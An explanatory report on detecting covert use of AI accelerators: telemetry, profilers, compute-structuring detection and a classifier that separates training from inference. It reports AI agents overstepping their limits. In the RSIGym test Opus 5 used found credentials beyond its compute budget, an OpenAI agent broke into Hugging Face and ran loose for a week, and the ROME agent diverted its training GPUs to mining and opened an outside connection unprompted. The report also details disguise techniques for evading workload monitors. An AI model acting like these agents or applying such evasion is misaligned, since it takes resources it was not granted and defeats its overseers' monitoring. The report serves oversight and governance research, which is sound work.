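# Hardware-based defences against covert use of AI accelerators

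## Accelerators, workloads and the people who might misuse them

AI accelerators are chips for the large matrix calculations behind modern artificial intelligence. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and NVIDIA designs most of those in data centres. Cloud companies rent accelerators out by the hour, AI developers group them into clusters of many thousands, and governments have begun to write rules about what may run on them. Covert use means running a computing job, or *workload*, that is unknown to or not authorised by a party entitled to know about it. That party may be the cluster's owner, the cloud company that rents it out, a regulator, or an inspector under a treaty.

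The *verifier* is whoever checks how the chips are used. The *operator* runs the machines and controls their software, and may also give the verifier a *declaration* stating which workloads run on which chips. Most evidence about a chip's activity comes from software, which is a problem when the operator is the suspect. Hardware-based defences instead use evidence from the current a chip draws, the time it needs for a task, the size of its memory, the keys built into it, its location, and the cables leaving the building. Which of these helps depends on who the suspect is and which parts of the machine that person controls.

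### How a job reaches the chip

On a shared cluster, a user with an account starts a job by sending a request to a scheduler. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, has a central manager program that queues pending jobs and allocates machines, and the GPUs in them, for a set time. A small program on each machine runs the work and returns its status. SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, lists optional components that store a history of jobs and collect each job's energy use. An owner looking for an unexplained job would start with those records, but whoever administers the scheduler usually controls the records too.

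The job then starts on the *host*, the server whose processor and operating system send work to the accelerator. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* states that applications always start on the host's processor. The program then copies data into the GPU's memory and launches *kernels*, functions that run on the GPU as many parallel threads, often millions. The GPU consists of multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic units and a small amount of fast memory, connected to a much larger main memory.

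The driver sits between the program and the chip and has two parts. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced how it passes commands to the GPU in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. One part runs alongside the program. It translates each request into hardware commands, writes them to a buffer, adds an entry to a queue, and then writes to a "doorbell", a register that notifies the GPU of new work. The other part runs with the operating system's privileges and sets up the necessary memory in advance. The doorbell write bypasses the operating system for speed. To capture the commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the privileged part of the driver and set a trap on the doorbell, so even an honest host has no automatic record of everything it sends to the chip.

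The privileged driver also lets programs share a GPU. According to *VUDA* (2026), a study of GPU sharing, the driver sorts their command queues into groups that receive slices of time on the chip. Two unrelated workloads can therefore alternate on one GPU many times a second, which would help someone hide one behind the other.

Firmware sits below the driver and is the software that runs on the accelerator's own small management processors. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes one such processor, which takes over start-up and management tasks from the host. Its firmware comes with the driver, and an administrator can turn it off. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes a start-up chain in which permanent code in the chip authenticates the firmware of a security processor, which then starts the management processor. The firmware is therefore harder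 to replace than to turn off, because even an operator who controls everything above it does not hold the manufacturer's keys.

### Training and inference

A neural network is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications, and the numbers in its matrices, the *weights*, determine what it does. Training sets the weights step by step. In the *forward pass*, the chip runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error in the output. In the *backward pass*, it works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The *optimiser update* then adjusts the weights. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, counts a stretch of recording as training only if it holds at least one complete optimiser step, which is a sensible criterion because training requires updating the weights.

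Inference is the use of a model with its weights fixed. In a language model, it has two phases. *Prefill* reads the whole prompt at once, in units called tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces the first token of the reply. *Decode* writes the rest, one token at a time. To avoid recalculating intermediate results for earlier tokens, the chip stores them in the KV cache, which it must read again at every step.

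These phases run into different limits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains them with the roofline model, a rule that caps a chip's speed at

min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is the rate at which it can fetch data from memory, and I is the number of operations the workload performs on each byte it fetches. Below I = P/B the arithmetic units sit waiting for data. Prefill reuses each weight across all the tokens of the prompt, so I is high and arithmetic is the limit. Decode fetches the same weights to produce a single token, and memory speed is the limit.

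*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) lists the RTX 3070 Laptop GPU at 20.3 trillion operations and 256 billion bytes a second, which puts the break-even point at roughly 79 operations per byte. Decode for a single user with two-byte weights performs about one operation per byte, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The chip can therefore reach little more than 1% of its peak.

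Serving many users together makes decode more efficient because the chip can fetch the weights once for all of them, although it must still read a separate KV cache for each conversation. *HAWK* (2026) measured decode with 32 requests in a batch and found that the GPU's matrix units were 35% utilised in one typical operation and 22% in another. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, shows that very large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit, while very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit.

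Training mostly resembles prefill, because it processes many tokens in parallel and reuses each weight many times. Unlike prefill, it also has a backward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) put this pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model forward on it. They regard this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload cannot remove. But the constraint applies per token, so an operator can train on fewer tokens, or spread them over a longer time, and the power reading at any one moment need not look unusual.

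The evidence is mixed on whether each kind of work has its own level of power draw. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short burst of high power and decode as a longer run at lower power. But *HAWK* found that power does not closely track how efficiently the chip computes. On the two small GPUs in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, average power was essentially the same in both phases, because moving data also uses a large part of the power budget. So a single wattage figure is a poor guide to the workload. The pattern over time is more promising, since training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update that inference lacks.

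*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that when one chip runs both prefill and decode, most of its energy goes to decode, the phase least like training. But *HyPAIC* (2026) notes that large data centres commonly run the two phases on separate machines. A chip that runs only prefill does heavy matrix arithmetic all day, so a detector that equates heavy arithmetic with training will flag it even though its work is legitimate.

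### Five adversaries

A **tenant** rents chips from a cloud provider. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls the programs on the rented machine but not the host's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. The tenant might disguise training as inference, or split a large training run across several providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The provider is in a strong position because it can read the chip's own measurements through software the tenant cannot alter.

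An **intruder** uses somebody else's cluster without permission. This may be an outsider with stolen credentials, an employee with legitimate ones, or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. The most common motive so far is probably money. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 43 AI applications containing cryptocurrency-mining code on two model-sharing platforms, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The Replicate application was advertised as an image upscaler, and its author had configured the hidden miner for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU.

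AI agents are a newer kind of intruder. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that do AI research, the model Opus 5 found credentials in its workspace that let it query other models outside its compute budget. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, before a monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run. A more serious case came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during security testing. In a statement quoted in Moyo's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent carried out the whole intrusion, which reached some internal datasets and credentials. The agent had first broken into a sandbox on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as a base, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026). Moon (2026), citing Reuters in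 *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, reports that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed.

An intruder with an ordinary user's login controls about as much as a tenant does, while one with an administrator's login may also control the scheduler, the drivers and the logs. In either case the owner is a victim who wants the intruder found, and can install any sensor and open any cabinet.

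A **software-controlling operator**, who runs the data centre and wants to hide work from a regulator or treaty inspector, has no such owner overhead. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this operator chooses the workload, the numbers the chip multiplies, the numerical format, the clock speeds and the machine's idle states. The numbers, the format and the voltage that goes with each clock speed change how much energy an operation uses, while the idle states change how much power the machine draws on top of its computing. The verifier has a meter outside the chip that the operator cannot touch. Anything the chip reports through the operator's software is suspect unless special hardware protects the reading on its way out.

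An operator with physical access can also open the hardware, and may tamper with the verifier's sensors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits that halt an unlicensed chip. The design is mainly meant to stop a clandestine project with about a billion dollars and serious hardware expertise, though the paper also considers a state that unlocks its chips openly. The aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that takes a laboratory weeks per chip may succeed every time and still not yield a useful cluster. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the realistic standard against states is hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the equipment nuclear inspectors rely on, because nobody can promise hardware that resists tampering absolutely.

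The last adversary is an **off-the-books holder**, whose chips the verifier does not monitor at all. The chips may be stolen, smuggled past export controls, or missing from the declaration. The holder controls the software, the hardware and the building, and sensors are no help if the inspector does not know the rack exists. Only methods that account for the chips themselves can help, such as registries, location checks, licences that expire and searches for undeclared sites.

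### What a defence can aim at

A defence may try to *detect* covert use, *prevent* it, or let an honest operator *prove compliance*. Ansari similarly sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring, enforcement and verification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats classifying workloads, enforcing usage restrictions and verifying workloads as separate research problems.

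Detection requires the least from the operator, who need not cooperate or know how the detector works. It also produces false alarms and misses real cases, and the acceptable balance between these errors depends on who is watching. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would tolerate more false alarms, while a cloud company would rather miss some cases than accuse paying customers. Prevention has to work before the misuse occurs, and its errors stop legitimate work, which is why the off-switch design includes protection against wrongful blocking among its security goals. Proof puts the burden on the operator, and failing to provide it is itself a problem.

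One device might serve more than one aim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a second processor beside the accelerator, inside a sealed enclosure. Depending on its firmware, this processor could sign statements about the chip's work or enforce rules on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers both greater visibility for outsiders and direct enforcement. Most of this has only been proposed. Ansari judges that the mechanisms ready now mainly monitor or enforce by administrative means, while counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches still need research.

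Defences also differ in the question they address. The simplest is what kind of work ran, which Rahman and Tajdari reduce to whether a GPU is training a model. Applying legal thresholds requires knowing how much work ran. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a detector that correctly reports "training" does not show whether a run exceeded that threshold. Kimpson and colleagues work on this second question. They assume the declared work really ran, and ask how much more could have run alongside it without showing on the meter.

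Kimpson's study of supply current instead tests whether the work matches what was declared. The verifier records what the permitted workloads look like and flags whatever departs from them, so it doesn't need to collect examples of forbidden training or guess at future disguises. To avoid being flagged, a hidden job has to look like a particular permitted workload, which is harder than not looking like training. However, the method depends entirely on the declaration and the recordings behind it, and neither covers a chip that the operator left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore makes it a separate task to establish that no large-scale use of AI chips has gone undeclared.

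## What software-only monitoring can establish

A data centre already keeps plenty of evidence about what its chips are doing: user accounts, job histories, invoices, network logs and the chips' own readings. The value of this evidence depends on whether the suspect can control any step between the physical event and the person reading the record.

To produce a power reading, a sensor on the board measures the current the chip draws, and firmware converts the measurement into a number. The driver passes that number to a monitoring program on the host, which writes it to a file for an inspector to read. Someone who controls any of these steps can substitute a different number, and the file will still look normal. The coil Kimpson used to record supply current sits outside the chip and works without the operator's cooperation, so its readings bypass most of these steps.

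The test concerns forged evidence, but a suspect can also leave the records unaltered and disguise the work itself, for example by making training resemble inference. The records are then accurate but misleading. Better analysis can help detect disguised work, but it can't recover a reading that someone replaced before it reached the analyst.

### Accounts, job histories and bills

Accounts and permissions are mainly meant to prevent misuse, but they also link each job to a name. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and login times among the information that cloud providers hold. But a permission check only tests whether a credential is valid, and the credentials that Opus 5 found in the RSIGym case were valid. Administrators can create accounts and change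 permissions, and so can anyone who takes over an administrator's login.

A scheduler's job history shows who had which GPUs and for how long. This is enough to catch a job that nobody can explain, or a user whose GPU use suddenly triples. It is much less useful against someone who hides a second program inside an approved job, because the history will show an ordinary booking by an authorised user.

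When a company rents its chips, the provider keeps the billing records, so a dishonest administrator at the company may be able to delete a job from the local history but can't remove it from the provider's accounts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, treats billing anomalies and unusual purchases of computing power as a useful supplement to network evidence. However, billing records help only if the misuse adds to the bill. A company that has reserved a thousand GPUs for a year pays the same whether they train its own model or mine cryptocurrency for an employee.

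### Hypervisors and firewalls

The *hypervisor* is the software that divides a cloud machine among customers, or tenants, giving each one or more virtual machines. A tenant can't alter the hypervisor, so its records can be trusted when the tenant is the suspect. They show which virtual machine has which GPU and how much data each virtual machine sends over the network.

Monitoring from within the operating system shows little of the GPU's computation itself. *GPU Runtime Security*, by the security vendor Edera, describes this limit for eBPF, a Linux feature that lets monitoring programs run inside the operating system's core. eBPF gives a detailed view of the CPU's activity, but GPU work largely bypasses the parts of the system that eBPF monitors. Edera has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the doorbell write that Yan and colleagues traced, which also bypasses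 the operating system.

Network monitoring has a better record, and it caught the clearest documented case of an AI agent misusing accelerators. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent built to carry out software tasks. The developers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. During training, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

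The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, they found that it had started the actions responsible. It had diverted GPUs assigned to its training to mining, and in one instance had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address that would allow remote access to the machine. No task prompt included instructions to do either.

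The firewall detected the activity, and the agent's logs identified its source. Both worked because the agent did not control them. The job history would have been little help, since the GPUs were already assigned to the training run. According to *Let It Flow*, the first sign did not come from the training curves either. The case was both an intrusion by an agent and covert mining, and the mining probably made it easier to detect. A miner has to communicate with the outside world to be paid, and its traffic is recognisable, whereas a hidden training job on a single cluster can run for weeks without sending anything out.

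Even when hidden work needs the network, its traffic may reveal little. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so monitors can analyse only its volume and route. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that newer training methods, in which separate sites exchange updates only occasionally, need no more bandwidth than household broadband can supply. It concludes that the problem seems to favour the evader, but leaves open whether some detection method might work.

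Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring traffic to the few companies that serve frontier models. They regard these connections as the most reliable place to look for an escaped agent, because an agent that relies on a frontier model has to send its requests to one of those companies. But this covers only agents that use a remote model. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can observe less as a system moves from the cloud to local hardware.

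### Readings from the driver

NVIDIA's driver includes a library, NVML, that reports a GPU's power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and activity level. Reading these values once a second does not measurably slow the chip, and they expose nothing about the customer's model or data. A classifier can be trained to recognise AI training from these readings. This section considers where the readings come from rather than how reliable such classifiers are.

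If the suspect is a tenant and the provider reads the values from the host, the tenant can change them only by changing what the chip does. The provider loses this advantage if the tenant's own virtual machine runs the driver, as it may when the tenant rents a whole GPU. The provider then needs another way to get the values from the chip.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, a suspect who runs the host with enough software privilege can simply return forged values. They identify three places that need protection. The reading must come from a source that the operator's software can't alter. It must also be signed with a key held in hardware and carry some guarantee of freshness, or the operator could record the readings of a permitted job and replay them later. The monitoring program itself also needs protection, since an operator could replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.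 Ordinary driver readings have none of these safeguards, and a data-centre GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 keeps no sealed log to check them against.

### Counting operations with a profiler

A profiler, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow, reads counters inside the GPU that record how many operations each kernel performed and how many bytes it loaded. These counts are much more informative about a workload than power or temperature, because they follow from the sizes of the matrices that the program multiplies.

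*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to check the size of a model that someone else is running. Wider layers need more operations and more data, and additional layers mean more kernels, so the counts give upper and lower bounds on the model's size. The software then searches for a model that fits the counts but breaks the stated size limit. If there is no such model, the claim stands. This could help a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider of serving a small one, or a regulator who sets a maximum size.

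The published code for *Wave* shows that the researchers tested the required minimum on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU, setting it first at 75% of the model's real size, which the model should satisfy, and then at 125%, which it should not. For the maximum, they also tried to fool the check by breaking the model's large matrix operations into smaller ones. The published data for that attempt cover 14 configurations with a single layer size, so it is a fairly small test of how well the method handles disguise.

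Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 counters per kernel, and has an overhead of 1,200–5,300%. A job that normally takes an hour would therefore take 13 to 54 hours. The overhead comes from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, which is meant for debugging individual kernels, not for monitoring a data centre continuously. At 1,000 jobs a day, the 7–13% error rate would also produce 70 to 130 wrong answers daily. Most proposed rules require distinguishing training from inference, which neither of *Wave*'s size checks is designed to do.

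The overhead matters less for spot checks, and *Wave*'s minimum-size test needs a model to generate only two tokens. But a spot check covers only the moment it runs, and an operator who knows when it is coming can run a harmless workload at that time.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the overhead of collecting counters or to use them differently. *Penrose* (2025) aims to collect them from GPUs in everyday use with negligible interference, while protecting users' privacy. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares a program's counters with those from a trusted run of the same program, and a difference suggests that something has interfered with the computation. Rahman and Tajdari also discuss a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used hardware counters to find covert cryptocurrency mining. Gangwal's team predicted that miners might escape detection by slowing down, but would earn less as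 a result. That may deter a thief, but someone hiding a strategically important training run might accept the slower computation.

All of these methods depend on an honest host. The hardware produces the counts, but they reach the verifier through the driver and the profiling software, and whoever controls those can change the counts as easily as a temperature reading.

### Training runs split across providers

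Seferis and Fist use the term *compute structuring* for splitting a training run to stay below a reporting threshold, after the practice of breaking up a large bank transaction for the same reason. A developer might train in stages, starting each job from the weights the last one produced, or run several jobs in parallel that periodically share updates. Either way, the jobs may be under different accounts or with different companies.

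This is fairly easy to spot within one company because, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out, a single provider can see all of a customer's jobs together. To spot it across several providers, someone has to combine records that the companies regard as commercially sensitive, and competition law may restrict what they can share. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central regulator under anonymous customer identifiers. They think this would be technically easy, and expect the main difficulty to be getting the United States, the European Union and China to agree.

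One proposed method starts by classifying each job. The provider compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds. It classifies the job as training if it exceeds all three, even if the customer declared something else, as potential training if it exceeds one or two, and as neither if it exceeds none. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, the proposed threshold for individual jobs is 10²⁴. A developer would then have to divide a run of 10²⁶ operations into more than 100 parts to keep each part below the threshold.

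The next step adds up each customer's suspected training jobs over every possible period, and also adds up parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. The customer goes on a list for inspection if the total passes the legal limit C, or if the combined speed passes a second limit, R. Seferis and Fist would set R low enough that a run below it takes three or four years. For a run of C operations over a time T, that means

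R = C/T

If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations (C) and lasts three years (T), or about 95 million seconds, its average rate (R) is roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second. A developer could train more slowly, but the model would be years out of date when it was finished.

The sum is accurate only if each provider classifies its workloads correctly. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the limit, equally among four providers. If one provider mistakes its 3 × 10²⁵ share for a weather simulation and leaves it out, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁵ and the developer appears to be within the law. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue that this whole defence fails if tenants can disguise training from the companies that host it.

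Seferis and Fist think that crude classification is good enough. They argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs, so a large run will always cross the thresholds. They also consider an unnecessary inspection less harmful than a missed training run, since few companies can afford frontier training. The first point is convincing, but a large chatbot service can cross the same thresholds, and many companies now run one. The crude rule would flag them all for inspection, and the inspectors would still need a way to tell which were training.

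Spreading a training run over more chips does not necessarily help a developer hide it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a scheme in which each chip's firmware saves occasional snapshots of its work, and an inspector later examines a random sample of chips. A run that needs 1,000 chip-days leaves the same number of snapshots on 100 chips over ten days as on 1,000 chips in one day, but in the second case more chips hold evidence, so a random sample is more likely to include one of them. The paper proves that splitting a run this way can't lower the chance of detection. The proof assumes that the operator can't switch off or edit the snapshots, which software alone can't guarantee.

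Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the separate parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. They considered this a future risk, because the experiments they knew of used small models and few machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that sites linked by ordinary broadband could together pass 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, which suggests that the risk is now closer. Such sites would not need a cloud provider, so there might be none to classify the work.

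### When the suspect runs the host

An intruder who gains administrator rights can steal computing time and, depending on the system, may also be able to delete jobs from the scheduler's history, alter the driver, stop the monitoring program or create an account that looks legitimate. The intruder can then tamper with the evidence on that machine just as a dishonest operator could. This is true whether the intruder is a person with a stolen password or an AI agent that finds an administrator's credentials in a file.

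The owner still has options that a regulator facing a dishonest operator lacks. The owner can disconnect the machine or reinstall its software, and can still rely on records outside the intruder's reach, such as the cloud provider's invoices, alerts from a firewall that another team manages, or logs copied elsewhere before the break-in. The intruder can stop new entries from arriving, but the gap may raise an alarm. In ROME's case, *Let It Flow* describes no tampering with the firewall or the logs. If the agent had completely controlled the training servers, the firewall's alerts could still have revealed the mining traffic, but the logs linking that traffic to the agent might not have survived.

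Job histories, network logs and driver readings are little better as proof of compliance than the operator's own declaration, because an operator who controls the software can make them all agree with that declaration. Asking for more of these records won't help, since they all come from the same source. Contradictions between them may still expose a careless operator, and an honest operator can use the records to run its cluster.

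Physical access removes some of the remaining checks. Even if protected firmware reports a sensor's output accurately, an operator who can open the machine may be able to interfere with the sensor. If someone holds accelerators off the books, any logs are on machines the verifier does not know about.

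## Classifying workloads from the chip's own readings

Even with untampered readings from a chip, a verifier still has to work out which workload produced them. The same power draw could come from training, a busy chatbot or a physics simulation. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough attempt so far to distinguish training from other workloads using only the values that NVIDIA's driver already provides. They spent much of the study testing whether their classifier would miss training that they had disguised.

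### From nine readings to a label

The classifier takes nine readings from each GPU once a second: power draw, temperature, memory in use, two utilisation percentages, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip over its connection to the host.

Some of these readings are less informative than their names suggest. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of a sample period, at most a second long, during which at least one kernel was running. A tiny kernel that uses a small part of the chip therefore counts as much as a matrix multiplication that fills it. Memory utilisation is also a share of time, so it doesn't show how much data moved.

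The chip's power readings have gaps. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that the built-in sensor on the A100 and H100 sampled only 25% of the running time. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a driver update in May 2023 added instantaneous readings to the earlier averages, but new values still arrive only about ten times a second. These gaps matter more for brief events than for work that lasts minutes. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall and found that, during ordinary work, each additional watt the chip reported came with about 0.97 additional watts at the plug.

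Sampling once a second is a tighter limit. A monitor needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a repeating pattern, so at this rate it can't properly follow a cycle shorter than two seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's supply current from outside, and their paper, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), lists three models whose training cycle lasts only a little over a second. For such models, the driver's readings can't separate the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser update, so the classifier has to rely on slower patterns and on how irregular the readings are.

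It does this by cutting the record into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and calculating 166 numbers, or *features*, from each. Of these, 117 are statistics such as the average, spread and maximum, with 13 calculated for each of the nine readings. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a reading resembles its own value 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. If power rises and falls every ten seconds, its autocorrelation at ten seconds will be high. The remaining features include the power drawn per unit of utilisation, the share of time the chip is idle, and how long its memory use takes to level off.

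A *random forest* turns these features into a label using many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount or whether memory use was still growing. A single tree tends to fit quirks of the examples used to build it. The forest's trees are each built from a different random sample of the examples, and each question is drawn from a small random set of features, so the trees make different mistakes and their combined vote is more reliable. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees. The vote gives a probability that the window contains training, and the verifier decides how high that probability must be to raise an alarm.

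Much of the accuracy comes from combinations of features. The forest reached 98.2% accuracy, while logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% on the same data.

The version intended for use has two forests. The first uses every feature to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference, without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Those levels differ between GPU models, and an operator can change them fairly easily, so the second forest uses the pattern of the readings over time instead.

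### Why training should look different

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because of the calculations in each layer. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the layer's input X by its weights W:

Y = XW

In the backward pass, an error signal G arrives from the layer above, and the chip performs two more multiplications of the same size. GWᵀ gives the error signal for the layer below, and XᵀG gives the change needed in each weight. (The raised T means the matrix has its rows and columns swapped.) A model with N weights therefore needs roughly 2N operations per token for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. With 7 billion weights, that is about 14 billion operations to run the model on a token and 42 billion to train on it.

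Because the verifier can't count tokens, it can't tell training from inference by the amount of arithmetic alone. A chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens does as much arithmetic as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 to see how often they resembled training. In 101 of them (35%), the number of operations per byte of data fell within the range for training. One form of prefill matched training almost exactly.

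The forest's success at separating training from inference depends on an observed pattern in how the readings change over time. It ignores absolute power, so it doesn't measure the additional energy directly.

Other measurements support such a regularity. *Minos* (2026) recorded the power of an AMD MI300X running inference on a Llama model and found that it behaved very differently in the first second, during prefill, than in the roughly two seconds of decode that followed. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector built only from power records of Llama models in training. The detector recognised the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, and placed inference much further from the Llama examples. But it also placed the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, far from those examples. The pattern may therefore be specific to training language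 models, and a detector for training in general needs examples of other kinds of training.

### Accuracy on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA models ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The average run used only five GPU-minutes, so the data provide little evidence of how readings vary over a training run that lasts weeks.

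The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs kept out of its training data. It identified 98.9% of the windows that contained training (its *recall*) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that didn't. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, leaving out a different model each time, it scored above 99% on the B200 and 100% on the other eight. But it needed varied training data. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

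When trained on examples from all nine models, the classifier labelled every new undisguised run correctly, so the errors in the overall figures probably come from including disguised training. Some errors would be disguised runs it missed. Others may be ordinary inference that it flagged as training because it had learned from examples of training disguised as inference.

### Five rounds of disguise

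In each round, the researchers devised new disguises to evade the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of them. Once the classifier had trained on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A real evader could invent a new disguise, so a more realistic test is to train the classifier on all but one family of disguises and measure how often it detects the one left out.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection after retraining, with the tested family left out |
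|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Presenting training as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

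Across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, average detection of an unseen family was 95.2%. Including the two families from round 5 lowers the average to 92.2%. These averages weight every family equally, but an evader would pick the one that works best. Five of the 20 families were detected less than 90% of the time. One of the simplest, from round 1, was detected only 59% of the time. The hardest to detect, from round 5, was caught about 43% of the time. It mixes inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small number of parameters.

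The results for several GPUs are more encouraging, because training a large model requires many chips. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training on several GPUs, even when it had no examples of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic between GPUs that exchange results during training. None of the nine readings measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must detect the traffic through its effects on those readings. They expect the communication in bigger clusters to be distinctive too, but they tested no machine with more than eight GPUs.

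Rahman and Tajdari describe round 5 as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, an essay written in response, argues that under a treaty the evader would normally have the classifier. States that distrust each other would each insist on inspecting the detector, so the evader would receive it as part of the agreement. This is a strong objection for treaties, so the 43–87% range is a better guide there than the 95% average. A cloud provider, however, can keep its classifier private. The essay suggests publishing the method but keeping the time and target of each check secret. This would make it harder to prepare a disguise for a particular check but wouldn't help much against a disguise that runs all the time.

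Disguises also slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of 28% to 69% in training speed for four kinds of disguise. At a 69% loss, a month's training would take more than three months. Rahman and Tajdari expect such slowdowns to make evasion uneconomic for the largest models, though a government or group with a non-commercial motive might accept them. Some disguises also show up in the whole machine's power use. On the desktop computer with the smart plug, several made the host's processor work so hard that the machine drew 180–230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

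All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. Someone who writes custom GPU kernels would have finer control over the chip's behaviour, and the study didn't test disguises made that way.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 chips, 100 of which are training covertly. In one 30-second window, a classifier with 98.9% recall flags about 99 of the 100. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303 chips. The share of alarms that are right is

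99 / (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of alarms were correct. That share is higher than in this example because training made up 62% of their runs, whereas only 1% of the chips here are training. If all 100 training chips used the hardest disguise, the classifier would catch about 43 of them and still raise 303 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

A regulator would not act on a single window, because a day contains 2,880 of them. If errors were independent and it investigated every chip flagged at least once, it would end up investigating practically all 10,000 within a day. It could instead wait for three alarms in a row. The expected number of false alarms would then be

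9,900 × 0.0306³ ≈ 0.3

while about 97 of the 100 covert chips would still be flagged. Nearly every alarm would be right, at the cost of waiting a minute longer.

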